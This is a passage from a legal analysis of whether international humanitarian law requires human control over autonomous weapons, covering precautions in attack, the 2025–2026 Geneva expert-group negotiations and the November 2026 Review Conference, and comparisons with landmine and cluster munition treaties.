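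If he is right, the commander's side owes care for as long as the munition is in the air. The search between two strikes is still a military operation, even if no attack is under way. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations that Jensen helped to write, supports a demanding interpretation of "constant". It holds that the duty applies to everyone involved and requires awareness of the situation at all times, not only during preparation. If the same is true of munitions, it is hard to defend launching one without monitoring it when monitoring is possible.

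Jensen thinks operators must ensure that an autonomous system "can exercise constant care". He leaves the duty with people but lets the machine exercise the care. The wording of Article 57(1) is compatible with that view, and also with the view that only people can exercise care. It is too general for an engineer to determine from it whether a munition needs a video link.

### Effects that users cannot limit

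Article 51(4)(c) comes closest to a control requirement. It bans attacks with weapons whose effects "cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". A commander may not use a weapon whose effects she has no means of limiting, however carefully she thinks about the attack. The rule does not mention human judgment, and it does not require anyone to be able to intervene after launch if the limits set beforehand are sufficient.

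The ICRC concludes from the ban on indiscriminate attacks that users must be able to understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects in the circumstances. Otherwise, it argues, using the weapon is like firing blind. On this view, a commander who does not know what else might trigger her munition would break the rule, even if she knows how often it finds real radar trucks. The argument is persuasive where civilians are present, but users can limit the effects of a weapon that nobody can explain. Suppose the munition uses an opaque neural network, has fuel for two hours, and cannot leave its square, which contains only enemy forces. Its users cannot predict which vehicle it will hit, yet they have limited its effects in space and time. The rule's wording supports limits on area and duration more directly than it supports a demand for explanations.

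Article 51(4)(c) also bears on the circularity objection. Its phrase "limited as required by this Protocol" has the same form as "controlled as required by IHL", which critics of meaningful human control consider empty. States accepted the circular phrase in 1977, and lawyers still use it, because distinction and proportionality give it content. But the phrase sets no threshold of its own, so a commander cannot tell from it whether 25 square kilometres near a town is too much.

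### Surrender and wounds

Article 41 protects anyone who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight. The term covers people who are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or have been left defenceless by wounds or sickness, as long as they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. Someone can become *hors de combat* seconds before a strike, so a judgment made at launch is less useful here than under any of the other provisions.

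The words "should be recognized" prevent an attacker from escaping the rule by failing to look. But "in the circumstances" makes some allowance for what an attacker can perceive, since gunners shelling a distant trench cannot see raised hands. Neither phrase requires a human to recognise the surrender, so a machine that did so reliably would seem to satisfy the text.

The ICRC doubts that any machine working from general target profiles can recognize surrender. No single gesture of surrender has agreed legal force. For instance, the United States and Canada understand a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium and France understand it as surrender. Sensor data may also look much the same for a soldier laying down a rifle and one about to raise it. These are strong reasons not to use present systems against people, and the ICRC adds that using them on a large scale could amount to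 denying quarter, which Article 40 prohibits. But these reasons depend on limits in what machines can interpret, so better machines would weaken them.

The radar-truck munition is aimed at trucks, but the trucks have crews. If a crew climbs out and surrenders next to its truck, Article 41 forbids making these soldiers "the object of attack". But the object of the attack is the truck, and the proportionality rule in Article 57 covers only civilians, so the text leaves unclear how far the soldiers are protected from a strike on the truck. Whatever the law requires, a pilot who saw them could hold fire, but a munition that recognises only trucks could not.

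### Two readings of the same words

The United States reads IHL as requiring states and people to achieve a result, while leaving them free to choose the means. The required result is a lawful attack, judged by what could reasonably be foreseen, so the United States holds that a mere malfunction does not violate the law of war, even if it kills civilians. This reading fits the provisions that do not specify who must act, as well as the repeated use of "feasible", which adjusts each duty to the available equipment.

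The ICRC set out its reading in an October 2025 position paper, reissued that December with an executive summary. In the summary, it wrote that the three targeting duties "presuppose context-specific human judgement", and that people cannot delegate to machine processes the decision on whether an attack is lawful. It argued that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so IHL works only through the decisions of human beings, and some rules expressly mention the people who decide. Terms such as "military objective" also require value judgments that are hard to reduce to a formula. The user of an autonomous weapon can assess every possible strike in advance only if strict limits keep the possibilities few, so control over the weapon's effects is already a legal duty.

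The ICRC's argument is stronger on who owes the legal duties than on who must do the legal assessment. A company relies on human officers to meet its tax obligations, but they may let software calculate the amount. The ICRC therefore also needs to show that no software can do the legal assessment. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who gives this claim some support. He observes that algorithms learn from precise labels, but that the terms of targeting law are perhaps vague by design, which makes such labels almost impossible. Jensen thinks technology might overcome this limitation, and nobody can refute him by citing a legal text.

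The ICRC's argument about when an attack begins is also partly circular. One reason it gives for saying that an attack begins at activation is that humans must make the legal assessments and can make them only before then. That reason will not persuade anyone who doubts that humans must make them. The ICRC has a better argument in a 1996 treaty on landmines, under which several rules that usually apply to attacks take effect when soldiers lay a mine, before anyone steps on it.

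The United States is closer to the ICRC here than to Jensen. In its 2017 paper, it wrote that responsibility lies with people who have the authority to make "the necessary decisions and judgments" that an obligation requires. It presented autonomous functions as a way to help people apply the law, not to replace their responsibility and judgment. The ICRC lets machines carry out technical tasks, provided that a human assesses whether the machines are good enough for the attack to be lawful. Both would have the commander study the munition's error rate and the traffic before she launches it, whereas Jensen would let a program do all of this for her.

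The treaty text firmly supports this common ground. It places the duties on states and people, requires a forecast before launch, prohibits weapons whose effects users cannot limit, and maintains the duty to stop an unlawful attack for as long as someone can act on it. It does not settle how specific the forecast must be, how long it stays valid, or whether software may produce it, and it does not expressly require a means of recall.

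### Where the ICRC asks for more than existing law

If the ICRC is right about existing law, a rule that people must control a weapon's effects is not new. The ICRC more or less accepts this, since it describes its recommendations as grounded in existing IHL and expects a rigorous legal review of a new weapon to impose many of them already. It still wants a treaty because states disagree about which limits follow from the present rules and because those rules do not resolve every humanitarian, legal and ethical question. Such a treaty would have precedents, since according to Quéguiner the precautions in treaties on particular weapons merely apply obligations already in Additional Protocol I.

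What still divides the two sides is the content of the rule. The ICRC would take factors that the United States leaves to a commander's judgment, such as the presence of civilians, and turn them into fixed limits, some of which exclude attacks that IHL allows:

- It would confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The proportionality rule assumes that attacks may sometimes harm civilians. Even the desert mission, with 40 civilian lorries in view over two hours, would break the new rule.
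- It would allow only targets that are military by nature. Enemy troops often drive ordinary pickup trucks, which are military objectives because of how the troops use them. A weapon that hunts such pickups might be lawful today in an area that every civilian has left, but the new rule would forbid it.
- It would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which these would not create a significant risk of violations. That is not quite a finding that every use is unlawful, and the ICRC also relies on ethical grounds for the ban.

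By the earlier test, none of these limits is redundant, because each places some lawful uses outside *C*. The ICRC believes, however, that IHL already prohibits weapons with unpredictable effects because they are indiscriminate, so on its reading the proposed ban on them would mainly state an existing rule more clearly.

### Mines and air defence

The ICRC's reading is hardest to reconcile with weapons that armed forces have used for decades. If IHL required a human judgment about every individual strike, anti-vehicle mines and the automatic Phalanx guns on warships would be unlawful, but states have not treated them as unlawful.

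The ICRC avoids this result by treating the judgment as made when someone activates the weapon. The warship's crew can see that missiles are attacking and that no civilian aircraft are near, and it can switch the gun off. Its judgment covers a type of target in a small area for a short time. This sensibly explains why the gun is lawful, but it means a "context-specific" judgment need not be about a specific target. The commander in the desert can claim to have made the same kind of judgment about radar trucks, though with more civilian traffic and a longer search.

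Mines are harder to fit in because the judgment has to hold for so long. Suppose that events that would change the legal assessment, such as the arrival of refugees, happen at random in an area about once every ten hours. The chance of at least one after *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/10). That is less than 1 per cent for a gun that is active for five minutes, about 18 per cent for a two-hour search, about 91 per cent for a full day, and practically 100 per cent for a mine that stays active for weeks. The person who lays the mine can allow for foreseeable changes by choosing a remote place, fencing it off or setting the mine to disable itself, but can hardly judge the circumstances in which it will eventually explode.

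The ICRC acknowledges that mines had unacceptable humanitarian consequences and that states responded with special treaties. Those treaties may show that the general rules were too weak, or they may simply apply what the general rules already meant. Either way, a lawyer who accepts a mine on a mountain road has accepted a very general judgment made in advance, and would find it hard to argue that the same treaty words forbid a two-hour search of an empty desert by a weapon.

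### The convoy and the munition without recall

The American reading also runs into difficulty when a munition cannot be recalled. Suppose that after an hour the unexpected convoy of 500 civilian lorries enters the desert search area, and a patrol aircraft immediately reports it to the commander. The danger, an average of about 0.5 wrong strikes, has now "become apparent" to her. If she could recall the munition, she would have to do so unless the radars were valuable enough to justify the risk, and in the ICRC's view probably even then. If she cannot recall it, she may know that the law requires the attack to stop but have no way to stop it.

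The better reading of Article 57(2)(b) is that nobody breaks it by failing to do the impossible. The rule does not include the word "feasible", so a strict reader might say that someone violates it if she cannot stop an attack because her munition has no recall. On that reading, a gun crew would also violate the rule when a civilian walks into the path of a shell already in flight, which states can hardly have intended. Any fault must then lie in the decision to launch a munition that cannot be recalled.

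Suppose she knew before launch that there was a one-in-five chance the convoy would come. If she cannot recall the munition, the expected number of wrong strikes is 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. If she can recall it as soon as anyone sees the convoy, the number stays at about 0.04. If both versions are available and equally effective, the duty to take feasible precautions favours the recallable one, although the American remark about "smart" weapons leaves some doubt. If her army never bought that version, she may launch the other, provided the attack is lawful at 0.14. The safety of the people in the convoy therefore depends partly on what the army has bought.

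Even the treaty that the ICRC proposes would not fully protect them. It would require supervision and a means of intervention only "to the maximum extent feasible", with a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism as the fallback. A timer that disables the munition after two hours would meet the fallback requirement but would not protect a convoy that arrives after one hour. A shorter limit would give more protection. If the commander replaced the two-hour search with four 30-minute searches, she could check the traffic before each launch and cancel the third when the patrol aircraft reported the lorries.

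## What states said in the negotiations up to November 2026

When a treaty's wording leaves a question open, lawyers look at what states say and do about it. If the parties agree on what the treaty means, their agreement guides its interpretation. For customary law, states' statements can show *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires a practice. The expert group's debates are relevant to both treaty interpretation and customary law, because governments explained there what they think IHL already requires of people who use autonomous weapons. But governments were also negotiating a text, so a delegate may have called something existing law only because they wanted it in the text.

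### From guiding principles to draft elements

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that states began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014 and decided in 2016 to set up the expert group. The group's early conclusions were general. Its 2019 guiding principles allowed human-machine interaction to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. In its report that year, the group added that human beings must make certain judgments in good faith, based on the information available to them at the time. In 2023 it listed measures that states should take where necessary, such as limiting the types of targets and the duration and area of an operation.

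Later in 2023, the parties to the Convention asked the group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements could therefore end up in a treaty, a political declaration or in no instrument at all. From 2024 the group worked on a draft by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, which delegates called the "rolling text". The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provided that context-appropriate "human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, in particular IHL. It did not use the word "meaningful".

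On its own, that sentence is close to circular, because it measures control by compliance. Five measures, by which states "should" ensure such control, gave more guidance:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, a human assesses the legal obligations, and ethical considerations receive due regard.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
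- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
- The weapon operates only within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

The draft was also ambiguous about whether human control was a separate duty. The sentence on control appeared among the prohibitions and requirements for autonomous weapons rather than among the general principles of IHL that the draft restated, but it described control as necessary for compliance.

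The chair issued a new version on 5 June 2026 and a draft final report on 7 July, according to a list of documents from UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. The fifth measure was no longer in the text by the final session, which opened on 31 August. In August the chair proposed new wording for four linked paragraphs on the human element (35 to 38), and the group spent most of 1 September on them.

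### "Control and human judgement"

The most visible change was from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that morning's meeting, the chair said several delegations had told him that putting "human" directly before "control" was ambiguous. To balance the change, he added a sentence under which human beings exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine, from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the use will comply with IHL. He described the two changes as a package deal. Speech-recognition software produced the UN's transcripts of these talks, and none is an official record, so it is safer to paraphrase them than to quote them.

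The order matters because "human judgement and control" most naturally means that a human does both, while "control and human judgement" could also include control by a timer, a software boundary or another machine. Portugal feared that readers would take the new order to permit control without a human in the loop, and Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to attach "human" to both words. Egypt thought a state might point to technical controls alone and treat human judgement as an afterthought. Israel, by contrast, worried that the old order invited people to infer ongoing human control over a weapon's operation, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the afternoon.

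Sweden and Belgium had already compromised by accepting the old order, since they had started from "meaningful human control". Many of the states that disliked the reversal accepted it on condition that the rest of the package stayed strong.

### A rule of law or a way of following the rules

Türkiye, the first state to comment, said that human control over the use of force is not an established rule of customary international humanitarian law. It argued that state practice is still forming and has not reached the threshold for a freestanding requirement. However, it fully supported human control as a policy.

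According to the United Nations transcript of the morning session, the United States endorsed this point and built its own position on it. It described control and human judgment as distinct but related components of compliance with IHL, and denied that either is a legal rule or standard. It could not support a text in which IHL contains a standard of control that in turn requires a set of measures, but it could support one that explains how people use control and judgment to carry out the rules on attacks. It also preferred the term "control" to "human control", because weapons have for decades contained automatic controls that put human judgments into effect.

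The United States did concede, however, that people must use judgment to determine what the rules require when they use an autonomous weapon. It also said that they must put that judgment into effect through direct or indirect control, which may consist of measures taken before launch. It rejected the chair's proviso because it thinks that existing law requires no specific determination of legal compliance and that such a determination is not always practical. On this view, the commander hunting radar trucks must weigh the risks in good faith and limit the mission accordingly, but does not have to make a separate finding that the mission is lawful. This position is close to the one in the American papers of 2017 to 2020.

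Israel considers IHL sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities. It called human-machine interaction, judgment and control possible means of supporting compliance, not a standalone rule of IHL. It objected that the proviso might require a human determination for each specific use, and argued that the text should focus on the lawful outcome rather than the decision-making process that leads to it. Its own version would have let people exercise control directly or indirectly, provided that the use complies with IHL. This definition of control is circular because it relies on compliance with IHL, which control is supposed to support.

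The ICRC and Israel agreed that the control the ICRC wanted was not a new rule. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon, the ICRC said that IHL does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself, but that existing rules already require control over its effects in a specific attack. The ICRC saw this as a reason to write the control requirement down firmly, while Israel saw it as a reason to write down only the existing law.

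Several governments took positions between these two:

- Denmark said that IHL contains no explicit rule on human judgment and control, but that using an autonomous weapon lawfully always requires some human involvement.
- France reasoned that commanders must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects and must therefore exercise control over it, in a form that depends on the case.
- Australia regarded control and human judgment as a means of complying with IHL and not as a distinct legal obligation.
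- Czechia also denied that they form a new standard, but insisted that nobody may hand the legal assessment to another autonomous system.

Czechia's position poses the biggest problem for a simple version of the redundancy objection, because Czechia holds both that a control requirement adds nothing to IHL and that IHL reserves the legal assessment for humans. If the second claim is right, existing law already forbids the mission that software planned and launched without anyone looking at the plan. One state can therefore call a control requirement redundant because it thinks existing law is strict, and another because it thinks existing law is enough as it stands.

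Norway wanted to keep the words "human control" even if they stated no new rule. It said the phrase emphasises that people keep a central role in the use of force as technology lets armed forces delegate more and more tasks to machines. This reason is about what role people should have in war, and no targeting rule states it. Norway also said the phrase makes clear that people must interpret the law and apply it to the facts, and that they must be able to impose the outcome of their judgment on the weapon. Both of these points are claims about how IHL works, and most of the dispute that day concerned the last one.

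The United Kingdom tried to connect judgment and control. It said that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires judgments about expected effects and military advantage, and that armed forces carry out those judgments through "measures of control" over people and equipment, of which human mechanisms are only one part. The next day, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 2 September, it added that these measures may operate at different points in the chain of command. A training rule for operators, a boundary in a munition's software and an order limiting the search to two hours would all qualify. The British account explains how indirect control can be real control, but not how much control an attack needs.

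Sri Lanka and Russia differed more from the other states. Sri Lanka called indirect control a legal loophole and argued that algorithms operating without continuous oversight undermine distinction and precautions. Almost no other state claimed that IHL requires constant control, and the main supporters of a strong text expressly denied it. Russia accepted that people must control these weapons but wanted each state to choose the methods. It also objected to treating the predicted effects of an attack as a mandatory element of control, and asked who would decide afterwards whether the prediction had been correct. This objection is hard to reconcile with Article 57, which binds Russia and requires an attack to be judged by the civilian harm it may be expected to cause.

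### Care and capacity

Ireland proposed an alternative to the chair's proviso. Ireland accepted that control may be indirect and need not be constant, but its proposal would require people to retain the judgment needed to determine that the weapon's effects will comply with IHL, and the ability to act on that judgment for as long as the system operates. It argued that a decision made before activation means less the longer a weapon operates by itself, and it wanted to prevent a single such decision from replacing human judgment indefinitely.

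Pakistan gave the clearest reason for the second half of this proposal. It pointed out that the word "provided" turns the determination into a condition, and that meeting this condition satisfies the paragraph. A state could therefore fulfil its duty by determining in good faith that a weapon would comply with IHL, even if it could do little to constrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan noted that the United States also wanted people to give effect to their judgments, and thought the two sides were closer than they seemed, but they differed over what giving effect requires. Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. If personnel need only act with care and diligence, a diligent commander has done enough regardless of what the weapon was capable of.

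The chair's proviso and the Irish wording would treat the desert convoy differently. The commander may have taken care throughout, but she cannot recall her munition when the patrol aircraft reports the lorries. Under the chair's proviso, her determination before launch would decide whether the mission was allowed. The mission would not meet the Irish wording, because she could no longer act on her judgment after launch. Article 57 does not expressly require a means of recall, so the Irish wording would forbid a mission that existing law probably allows.

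Ireland said that existing state practice already meets the standard it proposed. Singapore doubted this. It argued that when an air defence system faces missiles that are seconds away, no operator has the time or mental capacity to intervene meaningfully, so a duty to retain control throughout the operation could not work and would contradict the idea of autonomy. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no person can abort the attack, though an autonomous weapon's own software might still be able to. Germany liked the Irish proposal but wanted to cut "throughout the operation of the system", because the words could imply constant oversight, which IHL does not require.

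Norway replied that the words do not mean that. If the law requires a judgment at a certain moment, people must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that moment. This answers much of Singapore's objection. A warship's crew cannot stop a burst that an automatic gun has just fired, but the law does not require a new judgment in that second. It may require one when a civilian aircraft approaches, and the crew can then switch the gun off. Norway's reply is less reassuring about the two-hour munition, which is in the air long enough for the facts to change.

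Norway also proposed an amendment requiring that people be able to give effect to their judgments "where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". It based this on the duty of constant care in Article 57, and said that a determination before activation is sometimes enough but not always. If constant care already requires the commander to reassess the mission when the convoy appears, the amendment adds only the means to do so. If her duty to judge ends at launch, the amendment creates both a duty to reassess and the means to do it. The disagreement over capacity is therefore partly the older disagreement over how long the duty of care lasts.

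The United States responded to Ireland's concern that afternoon by proposing instead a list of measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or to monitor the weapon and intervene, "to the extent feasible". This would help the convoy if the army has a recallable munition and a working radio link. If the army has neither, the American wording would require nothing more of it, while the Irish wording would bar it from launching the munition.

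### Whether IHL demands each measure in every attack

Delegations also disagreed about whether the four remaining measures were duties or examples. The ICRC said that autonomous weapons always require all of them, though the details vary. India, South Korea, Canada, Australia and others did not consider every measure necessary in every case. In its second statement, recorded in the United Nations transcript of the afternoon, the United States said that the IHL rules on attacks always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures that limit civilian harm. It said that feasibility affects how thorough each must be, but not whether it is needed.

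So most of the first measure restates law that even the United States considers binding in every attack. Two parts go further. The first is the requirement that a human make the assessment. The American replacement text did not specify who makes it, although the delegation had said in the morning that human beings must exercise judgment. The second is regard for ethical considerations, which IHL does not separately require and which the United Arab Emirates wanted to keep clearly apart from legal obligations.

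The second measure combines a general duty with particular ways of fulfilling it. IHL requires people to limit a weapon's effects. The United States thought that saying someone "can" limit them was too weak, because the law obliges people to do so. But IHL does not prescribe how. A limit on target types comes nearest to a universal duty, because a weapon that strikes whatever it detects cannot distinguish between targets. Even so, using such a weapon could be lawful in a small area known to contain only enemy tanks.

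Suitable limits on **duration and area** vary more. An automatic gun on a warship far from any civilian traffic may stay on for hours, and the right precaution is sometimes to move or delay an attack rather than shrink it. China wanted to delete both limits because armed forces can satisfy distinction in different ways. The ICRC pointed out that the draft prescribed no maximum area or period. This made the measure easier to accept as a general duty, but it also means that commanders must still use the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to judge whether the limits they set are strict enough.

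The chair had deleted the limit on the **number of engagements**. Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC wanted it back, as did Ireland, Egypt and Norway, which saw it as a practical way to require fresh authorisation. Czechia replied that a system facing many incoming threats may need many engagements in a very short time. How much a limit helps depends on the setting. Suppose the area near the town contains two real radar trucks as well as the 2,000 lorries, and the munition finds both trucks and has enough warheads. Without a limit, it makes two correct strikes and, on average, two wrong ones. If it must stop after two strikes, and real and mistaken targets appear in random order, it averages about 1.1 correct strikes and 0.9 wrong ones. In the desert, the same limit would reduce the average number of wrong strikes only from 0.04 to about 0.03. The duty to take precautions might well require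 such a pause near the town, but hardly in the desert, and not when a gun is firing at a salvo of missiles.

The third measure, on **changes to mission parameters**, has the weakest basis in existing law. IHL prohibits weapons with effects that users cannot limit, and a munition that rewrote its own target profile could easily fall under that ban. But a munition that halved its search area when it detected heavy traffic would also be changing its parameters, and this would make civilians safer. Türkiye was concerned about weapons that must defend themselves or finish a mission while the enemy jams their communications. Israel proposed forbidding only changes that would violate IHL, which would have made the measure redundant. The chair's version, which required a human to carry out or authorise any substantial change, would add to the law by forbidding unauthorised changes even when they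 are harmless.

India said that **deactivation** is not always possible, and certainly not always in time. The law already accepts this for shells in flight. The United States wanted to replace "in a timely manner" with a standard from the 1996 landmine treaty, which calls for neutralisation once a weapon no longer serves its military purpose. That standard would not protect the convoy, because the munition is still serving its purpose, searching for real radars, when the lorries arrive. A strict duty of timely deactivation would protect the convoy and would go beyond what IHL requires in every attack.

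The deleted fifth measure would have gone further still, because IHL has no general rule that a weapon must stay within a fixed perimeter. Read literally, the measure's phrase "military objects" would also have excluded enemy fighters as targets. In a working paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) presented its own limits on targets, including the ban on targeting people, as additions to the draft elements, which is some evidence that the elements did not already contain them.

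### The report of September 2026

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft, which he explained in a meeting (United Nations, 2026). At the United States' suggestion, he had replaced the general reference to international law with the wording in the Convention's preamble, "international law applicable in armed conflict". He had also split one measure in two so that its opening words would stand out. To describe which changes to a weapon mattered, he had replaced "substantially" with "material" because he considered "substantially" too vague. Switzerland and Austria called the revised draft a minimum basis for continuing. The United States was broadly positive but wanted the text to separate accurate statements of law from everything else.

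The group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September. The chair had stopped the clock that afternoon to gain time, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dated the agreement to Saturday. According to the United Nations transcript, he told a preparatory committee the following week that the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict. It also specifies how people exercise them and lists relevant measures. The report thus kept both the reversed order of the two terms and the link to compliance that makes the core sentence nearly circular.

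The report's definition of an autonomous weapon determines which weapons are covered. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded in the closing hours that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. A weapon is not covered if the people planning the attack have themselves chosen a specific target or group of targets, such as one particular formation, but it is covered if they have chosen only a class of targets and leave the weapon to find members of that class. The radar-truck munition is therefore covered, however narrow its target profile.

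Just before the final round, Türkiye put its understanding of the text on record. It said that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control. It also said that "must" in the text reflects obligations a state already has, and that Türkiye's consent does not mean it regards those obligations as settled customary law. It read the measure on mission parameters as permitting autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a human authorised earlier. On that reading, a munition could halve its search area if someone had approved this option in advance, and the measure would forbid much less.

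### How bargaining colours the evidence

The consensus on this text is weak evidence of *opinio juris*, although a consensus text normally indicates something about what its supporters believe. The text does not prejudge its own legal status, and delegates said during the week that they could live with words they did not prefer. Peru accepted "control and human judgement" after years of supporting meaningful human control. Spain urged everyone not to let the perfect become the enemy of the good, and Portugal and France said that the group was not writing a treaty. Türkiye's statement weakens the evidence further.

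The December draft provided that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The chair removed the paragraph in September because some delegations considered "shall" to be treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. The deletion therefore does not suggest that states believe they may build weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

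Individual statements are more informative, especially when they go against what the speaker wanted from the talks. The United States, which wanted flexible wording, said that people must judge what the rules require, act on that judgment, and assess the effects of every attack with an autonomous weapon. Ireland, Norway and the ICRC said that the law does not demand constant direct control, even though they wanted strong wording. These concessions are good evidence of a shared view on both points, though Israel and Russia qualified the first and Sri Lanka disputed the second.

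Claims that served the speaker's interests deserve more caution. A state that opposes a treaty has reason to deny that human control has any legal status, since others may later cite an agreed text as proof of a customary rule. The United States said it saw this kind of risk in the broader reference to international law. Supporters of a treaty have reason to call human control existing law, because that makes it easier to accept, but also to call it new, because that makes the treaty worth having. Ireland did some of both, saying that practice already meets the standard of retained capacity and warning that if the measures became merely illustrative, the group would be left restating IHL.

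The record rules out a freestanding customary duty of human control for now, because such a rule needs general acceptance and states with advanced armed forces denied it outright. States have also not agreed on an interpretation of Additional Protocol I that would create one. The views of non-parties such as the United States, Israel and Türkiye count for less in interpreting the Protocol, but Australia and Czechia are parties and also deny that control is a separate obligation. The ICRC makes a narrower claim, that control over effects follows from the targeting duties themselves. This claim has considerable support in the debate, because the American list of what IHL always requires contains much the same elements under other names. The record shows only that states disagree about capacity after launch.

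### The Review Conference

The expert group had recommended that the Convention's Review Conference in November endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. By August, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the Convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements. Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but that the text should now become the basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

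The conference ended before dawn on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, attributed the failure to Russian objections after an all-night session. More than 100 states had pushed for new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted a treaty negotiated within a year. Instead, the parties agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reported that the 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate for a binding ban.

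This outcome is poor evidence of what states think the law is because, under the consensus rule, it reflects the position of the least willing party rather than the general view. More than 100 states want a treaty, but that is ambiguous evidence too. Some may believe that IHL does not yet require human control, while others, like the ICRC, may believe that it does and want the duty spelled out. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028. If they produce a non-binding instrument, it could guide designers and trainers, but it could not by itself make unlawful any attack that IHL now allows.

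## Comparable rules on mines, cluster munitions, lasers and nuclear launch

The November talks did not settle whether a specific rule would add anything. Earlier weapons treaties are comparable because general IHL already applied to mines, cluster munitions and lasers when states wrote special rules for them.

### Mines with a time limit

The United States, Israel and Russia are parties to the 1996 landmine treaty, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Protocol repeats the three targeting duties, which already applied to mines, and adds numerical limits for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, those fired by artillery or dropped from aircraft. No more than 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each must also have a back-up feature that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

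If an army scatters 1,000 of these mines, up to 100 may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, but only one may still work after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up may fail in at most 1 per cent of cases, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

Nobody could derive these numbers from Article 57. Laying mines with a 60-day timer in an uninhabited valley might satisfy all three targeting duties but would still violate the Protocol. By the earlier test, this use lies in *L* but outside *C*, so the rule is additional. Quéguiner's view that such treaties merely apply existing duties is still partly right, because the figures put the duty to take precautions into practice. But they fix one limit where the duty allows a range. The limit required little change from the United States, because its scatterable mines already self-destructed within 15 days.

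The Protocol sets no such figures for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines. It requires a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible", with a back-up that takes effect when the mine no longer serves its military purpose. In Geneva, the United States wanted to use this standard for autonomous weapons, and it adds much less to the general duty than fixed figures do.

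The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 went further and banned anti-personnel mines altogether. It defines them as mines designed to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) points out that this definition excludes mines that a soldier detonates by remote control after assessing the situation. The treaty therefore allows its parties to use a Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, if a soldier fires it but not if a tripwire does.

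Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. General IHL and Amended Protocol II still bind them. They would have gained nothing by leaving if general IHL already banned every anti-personnel mine, so these governments evidently thought the treaty added something to it.

### Cluster munitions that look for their targets

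A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosive submunitions. General IHL prohibited indiscriminate attacks with cluster munitions but did not ban the weapon itself. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, of crimes that included firing cluster rockets at Zagreb in 1995. The judges relied on the rockets' inaccuracy at that range and the city's dense population. Firing the same rockets at troops in open country might have been lawful.

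The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions removed that distinction for its parties by banning the weapons in all circumstances. It exempts a munition that passes all of these tests:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

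The Convention on Cluster Munitions permits SMArt 155, the artillery shell whose two submunitions scan for armoured vehicles. It bans the American CBU-105 bomb, which also uses sensors to find vehicles but releases 40 warheads from ten canisters. General IHL does not distinguish between a munition with nine submunitions and one with ten. An attack with a CBU-105 on a tank column in an empty desert could satisfy every targeting duty, but a party to the Convention may not carry it out.

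The exemption is hard to reconcile with a requirement that a human choose every target. The states that wrote it were trying to prevent indiscriminate area effects and unexploded submunitions, and they counted a sensor that picks out one object as a safeguard. The exemption does not depend on how much the gunners know about the area. Its tests do limit the number of strikes and the time a submunition stays dangerous, much as the draft elements and the proposals around them would do for autonomous weapons. The exemption is therefore a precedent for built-in limits on a weapon's effects, but not for a duty to have a human approve each strike.

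The United States, Israel and Russia have not joined the Mine Ban Treaty or the Convention on Cluster Munitions. These treaties show that specific rules can add to IHL, but not that the states most opposed to a control requirement would accept a rule that added as much to IHL as they did.

### A ban on lasers whose legality was disputed

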